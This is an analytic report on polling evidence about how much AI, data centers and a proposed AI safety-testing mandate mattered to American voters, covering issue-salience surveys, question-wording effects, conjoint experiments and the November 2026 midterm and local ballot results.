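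A minor issue should be more likely to come up when people can give more than one answer. In December 2025 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked 1,146 adults to list up to five problems for the government to work on in 2026. According to AP-NORC's *2026: The Public's Priorities and Expectations* (2025), 71% mentioned at least one economic issue, and 44% mentioned immigration. The report does not mention AI. Taxes came tenth with 13%, so at most 13% of people could have named AI. The share was probably far lower, since the report discusses answers that only 3% or 4% of people gave, such as the government shutdown and abortion.

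Gallup (2026) has the longest-running question of this kind. Every month it asks about 1,000 adults what they think is the most important problem facing the country. Its published results have no category for AI, and the closest is "advancement of computers/technology". Between November 2025 and September 2026, Gallup never recorded more than 1% for that category. In seven of those eleven months the figure was below 0.5%, or at most about five people in the sample.

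### Important issues and current problems

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005) that questions about the "most important problem" mix how important an issue is to people with how much of a problem it currently is. Someone who cares a great deal about the economy may have no reason to name it during a boom. A change in the answers may therefore show only that conditions have changed.

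Gallup's figures for 2026 fit this criticism. In February, fewer than 0.5% of people named fuel prices. By May, after the United States had gone to war with Iran, 4% did. Americans presumably needed gasoline just as much in February, but its price was not yet a problem.

Such a question is especially likely to miss safety testing, because testing is meant to prevent disasters that have not happened yet. A voter who thinks an untested AI model could one day help someone build a biological weapon might still reasonably tell Gallup that the country's most important problem is the price of groceries. But Wlezien's criticism does not fully explain AI's low rank, because AI got only 2% even on Pew's question, which did not contain the word "problem".

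### What happens when pollsters supply a list

Pew tested how much lists matter by giving another 1,761 adults the same question with five issues to choose from and a space to write in another. Daniller and colleagues report that health care rose from 4% to 19%, education from 1% to 5%, and the economy from 27% to 47%. One reason is that almost everyone given the list answered, while more than a quarter of those without it did not. But health care gained far more than its share of the extra answers, so many people must have picked it because it was listed.

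Pew's list of issues did not include AI, so respondents could choose it only by writing it in, and too few did for it to get its own line in the results. If Pew had listed AI, it would probably have received more than 2%, as education did, although it would still have been far behind the economy.

NBC's October 2026 poll did include an AI-related issue, "AI data centers", which 3% of respondents named. This is a poor proxy for concern about safety testing, because people may want fewer data centers due to noise, water use or electricity bills, and those who want tests for dangerous AI models may not object to data centers.

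The number of issues voters can pick affects the ranking as much as which issues are on the list. In *Voters Say*, a poll by the conservative advocacy group America's New Majority Project, 26% of voters picked the cost of living as their top issue, but 57% included it in their top three. Smaller issues can gain even more from extra choices, because many people who put the economy first can pick something else second or third.

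In the last AP-NORC survey before the election, 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). More chose the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the Iran war (64%). The survey covered 1,119 adults between October 8 and 12, and respondents could choose several issues.

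Gallup had registered voters rate each issue separately that month. Half called the economy "extremely important" to their vote, and half said the same of health care (Khatib, 2026, *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices*). The figure for data center construction was 30%. Democrats rated most issues higher than Republicans did (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*), so a high rating partly reflects how strongly a party's voters feel about issues in general.

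| Poll | How people answered | The economy | AI or the nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May 2026 | Most important problem, in their own words | 37% | Under 0.5% (technology) |
| Daniller and colleagues, July 2026 | One issue, in their own words | 27% | 2% (technology or AI) |
| AP-NORC, December 2025 | Up to five problems, in their own words | 71% | 13% at most |
| AP-NORC, October 2026, as reported by EconoTimes | Several issues | 85% | 35% (AI) |
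| Gallup, October 2026, as reported by EconoTimes and Khatib | A rating for each issue | 50% | 30% (data-center construction) |

The share of voters who pick the economy ranges from 27% to 85% across polls, so a percentage for AI is hard to interpret without the economy's percentage from the same poll. About 7 people named technology or AI for every 100 who named an economic issue in Pew's July survey, while AP-NORC's October survey found about 41 who chose AI for every 100 who chose the economy. The wording of the top answer also matters. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of voters in Pew's October poll called the economy "very important" to their vote, compared with 50% who called it "extremely important" in Gallup's poll.

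The low figures are probably better evidence of how AI affects votes. A voter who prefers one candidate on AI and the other on the cost of living has to decide which issue matters more to her. The 35% in AP-NORC's survey includes everyone who would put AI fifth. Ratings are even weaker evidence, because Leeper and Robison found that people who rate an issue as important give it hardly any more weight when they vote. If AI has an issue public, the 2% or 3% who name AI first are a better guide to its size.

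### Could AI be hidden under jobs and prices?

Issue rankings could understate voters' concern about AI because pollsters may record some of it under other issues. A man who expects a chatbot to take over his job might say that his main concern is "jobs", and a woman who blames a data center for her electricity bill might say "the cost of living".

Some concern about AI is surely recorded as concern about jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. The results also depend on how pollsters sort the answers, since "AI taking our jobs" could reasonably be counted under either AI or jobs. AP-NORC classified answers with software and had a person check its categories, while Napolitan News Service used a tool built on Google's Gemini.

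But too few people name jobs for that category to contain many answers about AI. Between November 2025 and May 2026, no more than 3% of people in any month told Gallup that unemployment or jobs was the most important problem. Even if all of them had been thinking of AI, adding them to the technology category would have brought it to about 4% at most. In Pew's July survey, 1% named jobs. The jobs category could include more answers about AI in AP-NORC's five-problem question, where 14% mentioned unemployment or jobs.

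Some concern about AI could also be counted under the cost of living, a larger category at 15% in Gallup's May survey. But most people who complain about prices are probably thinking of food, rent and gasoline. These polls did not ask which prices they meant or what they blamed for them.

Counting these answers as concern about AI would raise its rank but do little to help a testing mandate, because safety tests would not save anyone's job or lower an electricity bill. Tests might even make it easier for employers to replace people with a model, by reassuring the public that it is safe to use.

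### How AI could be 29th and still beat abortion

AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a set of slides from early 2026 by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests political messages for their effect on support for Democrats. But it had risen in importance more than any other issue in the past year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* then reported from the same research that AI had overtaken guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion, which seems hard to reconcile with its low ranking in the slides.

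Both can be true, because an issue ranked 29th out of 39 is still above ten others, which could include the five Gizmodo mentioned. Most voters did not rank those five highly that winter, though they are famous enough to make the comparison sound impressive. In AP-NORC's December 2025 survey, only 4% of people mentioned abortion or women's rights, down from 16% a year before, and 12% mentioned the environment, down from 21%. AI may have passed both issues partly because fewer people were mentioning them.

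It is also easier for an issue to rise faster than the others if it starts low. The economy, already at the top, could not rise at all. If Blue Rose Research used the same 39 issues throughout, AI can have climbed at most ten places, because it cannot have started lower than last.

The long list also lowers AI's rank a little, because it treats gas prices and child care as separate issues, while other pollsters would put both under the cost of living. AI would rank higher on a shorter list even if nobody cared about it more. But an issue can rank low on a short list too. For example, data centers came 14th of 15 issues in a ranking by TrueDot.

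Gas prices may have since overtaken AI as a concern. The share of Americans who were very concerned about gas prices rose from 34% in January to 56% in July, according to Daniller and colleagues. In the same July survey, 49% were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy.

### The trend up to the election

AI has become more salient, but mainly in surveys that prompt people to think about it. When Pew asked registered voters in 2018 what they wanted candidates to talk about, it reported around 30 kinds of answer, including trade and mental health at 1% each, and none about technology. By July 2026, AI was mentioned often enough to be listed separately, at 2%. The two surveys are only loosely comparable because Pew did the 2018 one by phone.

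AI was not among voters' leading concerns around the 2024 presidential election. In AP-NORC's December 2024 survey, people most often mentioned immigration (47%), the economy in general (30%) and inflation (29%). Blue Rose Research found that AI's importance to voters then grew rapidly from early 2025 to early 2026. Worry about losing a job to technology also grew, with Gallup measuring a seven-point increase in the period ending in late summer 2026.

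Yet Gallup's monthly question shows almost no change over the final year. Technology was at 1% in December 2025 and in April, August and September 2026. It was below 0.5% in May, June and July (Gallup, 2026), but the difference between those months and September could be a handful of respondents.

Other issues moved a great deal on the same question, so it can register change. Immigration rose from 10% in January to 20% in February, then fell to 8% in May. The war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February to 8% in April. An event that dominated the news for a few weeks, such as a cyberattack that shut down hospitals, could presumably cause a similar rise for AI. Slow growth in concern had not caused one by September.

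AI rose from 13% or less in AP-NORC's December 2025 survey to 35% in its October 2026 survey, but most of that increase could come from a change in the question alone. The first survey asked people to name problems themselves, while the second offered AI as an option. The October survey, the last before the exit polls, also covered adults in general, including many who would not vote, so it did not quite measure what influenced voters.

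### Which worries about AI come first?

Pollsters have mostly asked about AI's effects one at a time, which makes it hard to rank concerns about jobs, children's safety, electricity bills, data centers and loss of control. The best evidence is about jobs.

In March 2026 Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 people how concerned they were about several ways AI could affect jobs. Seventy-nine percent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI, and the same share were concerned that young people would find fewer openings. Seventy-seven percent were concerned that AI would eliminate whole industries faster than new ones could appear. Only 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year. People seem to see AI as more of a threat to the country's workers than to their own household, at least for now.

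Mentioning AI can itself raise these numbers. In the same survey, 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year for any reason, four points fewer than were concerned about losing one because of AI. Job losses for any reason include those caused by AI, so the first figure should have been at least as high as the second. Some respondents were evidently reacting to the words "artificial intelligence" as well as to the risk of unemployment.

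AI ranked sixth on Pew's list of eight economic worries. Forty-nine percent of adults were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, compared with 54% about the price of electricity, 44% about people who want to work not finding jobs, and 18% about the stock market. The costs of health care, food, housing and gasoline also ranked above AI. Nearly half the people in this survey were very concerned about AI's economic role, yet only 2% of those who could name any issue named technology or AI.

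It is harder to tell how voters rank the risk of losing control of AI. Blue Rose Research found that 69% of people expected AI to be mostly harmful if it became more intelligent than humans, while 17% expected it to be mostly beneficial. These are predictions about a hypothetical future, and they don't show how much people worry about it compared with immediate concerns such as rent.

Safety testing does not appear as an option in any of these comparisons, partly because it is a remedy and pollsters usually rank problems. Voters do sometimes name remedies in response to open-ended questions. In Pew's July survey, 1% of people said they wanted candidates to talk about term limits, which was enough for Pew to report it separately. Anyone who asked for safety testing was most likely counted in the "Tech/AI" category, whose 2% also included people concerned about jobs, data centers, chatbots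 and any other technology issue. The share of people who thought of testing first must have been very small.

Far more people support testing rules than see AI as an important election issue. In a Quinnipiac University poll that September, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards for AI even if the standards slowed development, according to EconoTimes. If that poll and AP-NORC's October survey are both accurate, at least 51% of adults support such standards but don't count AI among the most important issues in their vote.

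Blue Rose Research argues in its slides that talk of policy specifics, timelines and regulation is "missing the point" for voters, who want to know who is looking out for them. The firm found that 58% would rather have the government help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even at the expense of tech companies' profits, while 20% preferred incentives for those companies to innovate. This supports the claim that voters care about jobs, but it doesn't rule out that they also care about testing, because the firm never asked people to choose between protection from unemployment and protection from dangerous AI models.

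The firm also drew on experiments with more than 1,000 political videos and found that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. The firm's example promised a guaranteed new job, health care and housing to people who lost their work to AI. An issue can therefore rank 29th and still be useful in an advertisement, but this example was about economic support rather than safety testing.

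### An issue without a party

Many voters don't feel that either party represents them on AI. Daniller and colleagues asked adults which party they agreed with on various policies, and 51% said neither on AI. The next highest figure was 33%, for the budget deficit. On AI, 23% agreed with Republicans and 22% with Democrats, and only 17% agreed strongly with either party.

The 51% who said "neither" probably include people who dislike what both parties have done about AI and people who don't know what either party wants. Pew did not offer "don't know" as an answer, so people with no opinion would naturally have chosen "neither". Whichever group is larger, a voter who puts AI first would often struggle to decide which party to support.

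### What congressional staff believe

Politicians respond to what they think voters care about, and they rely heavily on their staff to judge what that is. In April 2026 Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress, asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Only 6% chose AI and data centers, which Punchbowl combined into one option. By comparison, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 74% chose the economy.

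Similar shares of Democratic staff (7%) and Republican staff (5%) chose AI. The gap was much wider on health care, which 55% of Democrats but only 20% of Republicans chose. Fourteen percent of staff chose energy, more than twice the share that chose AI, and some of them may have counted data centers' effect on electricity bills as an energy issue. The published figures contain at least one error, because the total for crime (9%) is higher than the figure for either party (2% and 6%), so small differences are not very reliable.

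The 6% is the share of staff who thought AI would be one of voters' top three issues, not the share of voters who care about AI. None of the rankings above put AI in the top three, so the other 94% were right. They may still have thought that AI ranked fifth or that it was growing quickly as an issue, but Punchbowl's question didn't measure that.

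## Can polls show whether a candidate's position on testing would change votes?

Ordinary polls are bad at showing this, because people asked how a candidate's position would affect their vote tend to say only whether they agree with it. Experiments in which people choose between hypothetical candidates work better. Such experiments on other issues suggest that a popular position can raise a candidate's vote share by several percentage points, but that the candidate's party matters much more.

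### "More likely" and "less likely"

Pollsters usually ask whether a position would make people more or less likely to vote for a candidate. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) found nearly 200 questions about attitude change in state and national polls from 2017 and 2018. The largest group was about how policy positions affected support for candidates.

Common Sense Media asked voters a similar question about AI in May 2025, after the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The ban, which the Senate later removed, was an example of *preemption*, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. In *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), 52% of 1,022 voters said the ban made them less likely to support the bill, and 15% said it made them more likely to.

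This doesn't mean that the bill lost half its supporters because of the ban. In the same poll, 59% of voters opposed the ban, and many of them may have used the second question to say so again. Some probably already disliked the bill because of its tax cuts, so they had no support to withdraw. The question was also about a bill rather than a candidate. Common Sense Media had led 77 organizations in a campaign against the ban.

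Other polls are even less direct. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), published a week before the 2026 midterms, reported on a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. Fifty-eight percent opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Mousicos suggested that fears about AI could influence the election. But voters can oppose superintelligence without wanting a testing mandate, and they can still choose a candidate because of grocery prices.

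Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters say it is essential or important that the 2028 presidential candidates have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Someone who cares only about jobs could agree. A candidate who promised to leave AI companies alone would also have a clear plan, so the figure doesn't show which position voters would reward.

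### Reporting a side instead of a change

In 2017 a polling firm asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Twenty-nine percent said "more likely", which appalled some commentators who took it literally. Graham and Coppock think these voters meant that they supported Moore anyway. They call answering a different question from the one the pollster asked *response substitution*.

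They tested the idea by asking about Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. One group read about the accusation and said whether it made them more or less likely to support him against a moderate Democrat. In that group, 87% of Democrats said "less likely", while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference.

Other people were randomly assigned to read about Cornish with or without the accusation, then rated how likely they were to support him. The accusation had almost no effect on Democrats' ratings, presumably because few of them would have voted for him anyway, but it lowered Republicans' ratings by two points on a seven-point scale. Answers to the direct question were therefore misleading about which party's voters the accusation would affect.

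The same could happen with a testing mandate. If a Republican candidate opposed one, many Democrats might tell a pollster that this made them less likely to vote for him, even though they would not have voted for him anyway. He could lose votes only among Republicans and independents, and some of them might say his position made no difference.

Graham and Coppock repeated the comparison for ten pieces of information, with separate results for Democrats and Republicans. In 12 of the 20 cases, the direct question got the direction of the effect wrong. Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because a few of the real effects were close to zero, so chance can decide their direction. Some groups also had fewer than 40 people. Still, a method that gets the direction wrong in more than half the cases is a poor guide to an election.

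In one of Graham and Coppock's tests, 70% of Republicans who read a list of what was in the 2017 tax cuts said it made them more supportive of the law, according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*. In another group, which was first asked how strongly they supported the law, only 30% of Republicans said the list had made them more supportive. The difference shows that many people in the first group used the question to express their opinion of the law, not to report a change in it.

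The answer "more likely" also doesn't show how much more likely. A loyal Democrat whose chance of voting for her party's candidate rises from 95% to 96% can truthfully say she is more likely to vote for him. If millions of loyal Democrats are like her, the poll will show a large effect, but the candidate will gain very few votes.

Graham and Coppock recommend asking two questions instead. If a senator had voted against a testing mandate, a pollster would remind people of that vote and ask how likely they were to support her. The pollster would then ask how they would have answered if they hadn't known about the vote. The difference between a person's two answers is that person's own estimate of how much the vote changed their support.

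The two-question method produces much smaller effects than asking people directly whether their views have changed. When Graham and Coppock asked directly whether a senator's vote on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court had changed people's support for that senator, large majorities of Democrats and Republicans said it had, but the two-question method showed only a small effect. In a test described in SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change*, 39% of people said directly that they had become more concerned about COVID, compared with 17% under the two-question method.

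People can still guess wrong about what they would otherwise have thought. In 6 of Graham and Coppock's 20 comparisons, the two-question estimate differed from the experimental result by more than chance could easily explain. Pollsters could better measure the effect of a candidate's position on a testing mandate by telling a random half of their sample about it, then asking everyone the same question about how they would vote.

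### What voters say influenced them

In a late October 2026 survey of 1,952 registered voters, the polling firm TrueDot tested how much the wording of such questions matters (Lundry 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). OpenAI paid for the survey, which was about data centers rather than safety testing.

TrueDot split its sample in half at random. It asked one half how much the candidates' data-center positions had affected their choice, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only the 33% who said yes were then asked how much.

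The true gap may be wider than 24 points, because the 33% includes people who reported only a slight influence and the 57% does not. The first question is worded as if data centers had some influence, and a polite respondent may go along with that, whereas the second wording makes it easy to say no.

OpenAI needs data centers and would presumably like politicians to think that opposing data centers wins few votes. That is a reason to be careful about treating 33% as the correct answer. The yes-or-no question could also have led some people to dismiss a small but real influence. A biased sample would not explain the gap between the two figures, though, because they come from random halves of the same survey.

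Even the 33% probably overstates how many votes changed. A Democrat who dislikes data centers may sincerely say the issue influenced her vote for a Democrat who opposes them, even if she would have voted for him anyway. When TrueDot asked people for the most important issue in their vote, only 3% named data centers. Lundry also reports that 28% said the feeling that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centers themselves.

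Exit poll questions about how big a factor AI was have the same problem. A poll about safety testing probably would too, perhaps more so. Many voters have seen a data center or a campaign ad about one, but a voter who had never thought about testing mandates could still say they mattered "some" because that seems like the responsible answer.

### Choosing between invented candidates

Pollsters can ask people to choose between candidates instead of asking them to explain their choices. Napolitan News Service (2026) did this in May with two imaginary candidates, one who wanted to ban new data centers because of their energy and water use and another who wanted to build them for the jobs and tax revenue. The result was 41% to 42%, with 17% unsure.

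These candidates had no party and no other policies, so voters could choose between them only by their positions on data centers. The results are similar to those of a plain opinion question in the same survey, in which 40% opposed a new data center in their community and 49% favored one. A similar question about testing would produce a landslide for the candidate who supported it, but would not show whether anyone would cross party lines to vote for her.

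Candidate-choice experiments, also called conjoint experiments, avoid this problem by varying several of the candidates' characteristics at once. Suppose researchers show each respondent many pairs of invented candidates, with one from the respondent's own party and one from the opposing party. Each candidate either supports or opposes a testing mandate. The table uses invented numbers to show how often people might choose each type of candidate.

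| Candidate's party | Supports a testing mandate | Opposes a testing mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own party | 66% | 58% |
| The other party | 42% | 34% |

Supporting a mandate raises a candidate's chance of being chosen by 8 percentage points here, whichever party the candidate belongs to. Sharing the respondent's party raises it by 24 points. If these effects add up, people choose their own party's candidate 62% of the time when both candidates support a mandate, and 54% of the time when only the other party's candidate does. The researchers estimate these effects without asking respondents what influenced them.

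An effect of 8 points could still decide an election. Democrats and Republicans favor opposite candidates, so the effects of party cancel out in an evenly divided district, while support for testing is common in both parties. In this example, a candidate who supported a mandate would beat an opponent who didn't by 58% to 42%. The margin would be smaller in a real election, because real voters are much more loyal to their parties than the hypothetical voters in this example.

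The invented numbers are not far from what researchers have found on other issues. In Leeper and Robison's experiment, 743 Americans each chose between five pairs of presidential candidates in December 2016. People were about 22 points more likely to choose a candidate from their own party than one from the other party. A candidate who strongly opposed raising taxes on the wealthy did about 8 points worse than one who strongly supported it.

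Taxing the wealthy is a useful comparison because it is also a popular policy. But Americans have heard politicians argue about it for decades, and the 8-point gap is between the two most extreme positions. A candidate who opposed a testing mandate would probably say she preferred voluntary testing, which sounds much milder than strong opposition. A candidate's position on testing could therefore have an effect smaller than 8 points, although fear of a dangerous AI model might make it larger.

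Importance ratings made no consistent difference in this experiment, which is also a reason to doubt that we can learn much about votes from the 81% in Harbath's poll. Leeper and Robison even told some people that one of the issues, a trade agreement, was probably not relevant to them. These people rated the issue as less important, but the candidates' positions on trade affected their choices about as much as anyone else's. People may describe their views on an issue quite accurately without knowing how much the issue affects their vote.

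### When nearly everyone agrees

If people can't say how much an issue matters to their vote, researchers can try to infer it from their choices. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan did this for 34 issues with 6,070 British voters in *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate* (2019). Each voter gave their position on seven issues, with five options for each. They then chose three times between two invented candidates who took random positions on three of those issues. An issue matters a lot to voters' choices if they tend to reject candidates who disagree with them on it.

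Hanretty and colleagues turned these choices into a score for each issue. The score is the average penalty that one randomly chosen voter would impose on a candidate who held the views of another randomly chosen voter. With only two possible positions, it would be

$$2p(1-p)d,$$

where $p$ is the share of voters who support the policy and $d$ is the penalty for disagreeing. The first part, $2p(1-p)$, is the chance that two random voters disagree.

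An issue on which nearly everyone agrees therefore gets a low score. The score is $0.5d$ if voters are evenly divided, but only $0.18d$ if 90% support a policy, as 90% of Trump voters supported testing in the Institute for Family Studies poll. Voters would have to punish disagreement about testing nearly three times as hard for testing to score as high as an evenly divided issue.

For example, British voters heavily punished candidates who wanted to privatize the National Health Service, but private involvement in the service ranked only 23rd of the 34 issues. Almost 80% of people wanted little or no private involvement, and fewer than 5% wanted partial or full privatization.

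A candidate who opposed a testing mandate could lose votes even if the issue had a low score. The low score might only mean that the issue was unlikely to divide the electorate. Opinion is so lopsided that few candidates have a reason to take the unpopular side, and they would notice the penalty only if one of them did.

Hanretty and colleagues also found that an issue can affect people's choices even when politicians hardly discuss it. The death penalty tied with Britain's relationship with the European Union for the highest score, though no major party had campaigned on it in the previous election. A few months earlier, the same people had been asked to name their most important issue, and 31% said Europe and 13% said terrorism, after three attacks in four months. Their answers were concentrated on a few issues and mostly reflected the news. AI's low rank in American polls therefore doesn't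 rule out that a testing mandate would move votes if candidates openly disagreed about it.

But the death penalty is a simple issue that people have long had opinions about. It mattered relatively more to people who paid less attention to politics, while the regulation of energy sources, a more technical issue, mattered relatively more to people who paid close attention. A testing mandate could follow either pattern, depending on whether voters see it as a question of basic safety or of how to regulate an industry.

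The British candidates also had no party, and respondents knew nothing about them beyond three policies. Hanretty and colleagues acknowledge that people may have relied on issues they would ignore in a real election. Their scores are better for comparing issues than for predicting how many votes an issue would change.

### Experiments about AI

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, Institute for Family Studies, January 2026) reports an experiment on candidates' positions on AI with almost 6,200 Americans, most of them in six states. Each person read about one candidate for Congress, whose party and AI policy were assigned at random. The candidate was a Democrat or a Republican and supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers.

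Voters in both parties responded well to candidates who wanted to make AI companies liable. Supporting limits on state laws hurt Republican candidates in strongly Republican states, even among Trump voters, but not in other states. Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans will vote for candidates who agree with them about penalizing AI companies.

That conclusion is too strong, because Toscano and Stone asked people whether each policy would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Randomization ensures that similar people read about each policy, so the differences between policies are real differences in people's answers. But people can still use the question just to say whether they like the policy. Toscano and Stone themselves advise taking reports of changed votes "with a grain of salt".

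The experiment would have been much more informative if Toscano and Stone had asked simply how likely people were to vote for the candidate, and compared the answers with those of a group that read about the same candidate without an AI policy. It would still have needed a fourth policy to cover safety testing, because being able to sue a company after a chatbot harms a child is quite different from requiring tests before the chatbot's release.

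Other researchers have used the conjoint method to study which AI policies people prefer. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States, to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal gave priority to either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally.

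People were 12 points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This was about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States, where people also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies.

These 12 points and the 8 points for taxing the wealthy don't show that AI safety moves more votes, because the AI proposals had only three features, all about AI, and people had nothing else to base their choice on. In the tax experiment, a candidate's position competed with the candidate's party, age, religion and views on four other issues. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and none of their proposals mentioned testing a model before release.

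Their results also show that people prefer safety even when they have to give up some emphasis on innovation, which is stronger evidence than answers to a plain question about whether they support safety rules. But a Republican who would choose the safer proposal every time might still never vote for a Democrat.

A good experiment on a testing mandate would give each candidate a party and positions on both AI and the cost of living. It would describe opposition to a mandate as a real candidate might, for example as support for voluntary testing or as a warning about falling behind China. It would also include some pairs of candidates who agree about testing, because voters will often have to choose between such candidates.

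Even then, the experiment would measure the effect when every voter reads the candidates' positions, and in a real campaign most voters may never hear them. If supporting a testing mandate gains a candidate 8 points among voters who know where the candidates stand, but only one voter in ten knows, the candidate gains less than one point in the election.

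## Did AI change votes in the November 2026 midterms?

AI probably changed some votes in the midterms, but there is no good evidence that it changed many. Nearly all the evidence is about data centers, and none of it is about safety testing. In one poll, more than half of voters called data centers an important factor in their vote for Congress, but in another, only 1% said AI was what drove their vote.

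### One survey behind three news reports

Three news organizations seem to have separately measured how much data centers mattered to voters. According to Lundry, NBC News reported that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress, and the Associated Press reported that about one in four called AI data centers crucial. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes them as a major factor for over half of voters.

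All three used the same survey, the Voter Poll, which the research company SSRS conducted for the AP and all the major networks. Verasight, which contributed 52,414 of the interviews, lists the same clients. CNN's Agiesta wrote in 2025 that the networks and the AP were working together on such a survey for the first time since 2016.

NBC's 23% and the AP's "one in four" are therefore almost certainly the same result. The 56% is higher because it also includes people who called data centers a major factor. NBC and CBS both reported that 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, and the AP reported about three-quarters. These figures should count as one piece of evidence rather than as three polls that confirm one another.

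SSRS contacted likely voters shortly before the election by mail, phone, text, email and online, then followed up with those who had not yet voted. It combined their answers with interviews at polling places in some states (ABC News, *What you need to know about the Election Day Voter Poll*, 2026). The final sample was about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). With a sample that large, chance has little effect on the results, even for questions that SSRS asked only half the voters. SSRS also adjusted the results to match the actual vote, but that can't correct for voters who are mistaken about why they voted as they did.

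The question's exact wording also matters. Lundry summarized its subject as "AI and data centers", but the AP, CBS and the libertarian magazine Reason all refer to "AI data centers". If SSRS used the second phrase, the 56% doesn't measure concern about AI in general, and a voter who feared dangerous AI models had no way to say so.

### Why 56% and 1% can both be right

The 1% figure comes from a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said in a webinar that AI ranked last among the options when Cygnal asked people what drove their vote (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

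| Source of the figure | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voter Poll, reported by NBC | Voters who called data centers a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| Voter Poll, reported by CBS | Voters for whom data centers were a major factor | Over half |
| Voter Poll, reported by the AP | Voters who called data centers a crucial factor | About 25% |
| Cygnal | Voters who said AI drove their vote | 1% |

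The same voter could fit all of these results. Suppose she calls corruption and the cost of living crucial to her vote, and calls the war with Iran and data centers major. She would be counted in NBC's 56% but not in the AP's one in four, and she would tell Cygnal that prices drove her vote.

Most voters seem to have had several reasons like this. In the NBC figures that Lundry gives, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war with Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. Data centers were lowest, at 56%. On average, voters called almost four of these five issues crucial or major.

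If Cygnal's figure is right, hardly any of the 23% who called data centers crucial can have thought of AI as their main reason for voting. Some of them may have chosen another option because Cygnal's option was about AI, and a voter angry about a data center could reasonably have answered "the cost of living". Cygnal's result is close to the 3% who named data centers as their top issue in two polls shortly before the election, so the firm's Republican ties probably don't explain it.

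Like the answers in TrueDot's wording test, the 56% probably overstates how many votes changed. It could also include people who favored data centers, such as construction workers who voted Republican because they wanted the jobs.

### How many opponents switched parties?

CBS News reports that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, and says this opposition helped Democratic candidates. But most opponents would have backed Democrats even if data centers had changed no votes, because Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers. In the CBS figures that Lundry cites, opposition to a local data center was 87% among Democrats, 78% among independents and 62% among Republicans.

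ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) shows that Democrats, independents and Republicans each made up about a third of voters. Democratic House candidates won 98% of Democrats, 56% of independents and 6% of Republicans. If the data center issue had no effect and its opponents voted like everyone else in their group, we estimate that about 59% of them would have voted Democratic. We could credit data centers with a difference only if CBS showed that the actual share was clearly higher.

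Although 62% of Republicans opposed a local data center, only 6% voted for a Democrat, so at least nine in ten of those opponents did not vote Democratic. Those who did may have had other reasons, such as the war or the price of food.

Data centers could still have changed more votes than this. Republicans who were fed up with their party may have told SSRS they were independents, and any who stayed home would not be in the survey. Independents were also less attached to either party, so an issue was more likely to change their votes. But most Republicans who disliked data centers clearly didn't dislike them enough to vote for a Democrat.

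### The local votes on data centers

Some voters also decided on data centers directly. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council approved four rezonings covering about 546 acres for data centers, and residents gathered enough signatures to put all four on the November ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still overturned every rezoning, with about 80% voting against them.

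These were 4 of the 47 local measures that Lundry tracked across ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46 of the 47. It got 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes cast overall, and its margin on the typical measure was even wider.

Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted 40 wins out of 41. According to Mills, voters approved 27 restrictions and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped data centers. Lundry also counts 13 defeated proposals, so his six additional measures must be restrictions that passed. The counts probably differ because it is not always obvious which measures are about data centers. Nine of Lundry's measures never use the words "data center", and some of them deal with zoning or large developments in general. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026)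 lists a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage among Ballotpedia's 41. Reason reported two losses out of 41 on the day after the election, presumably because the results were still incomplete.

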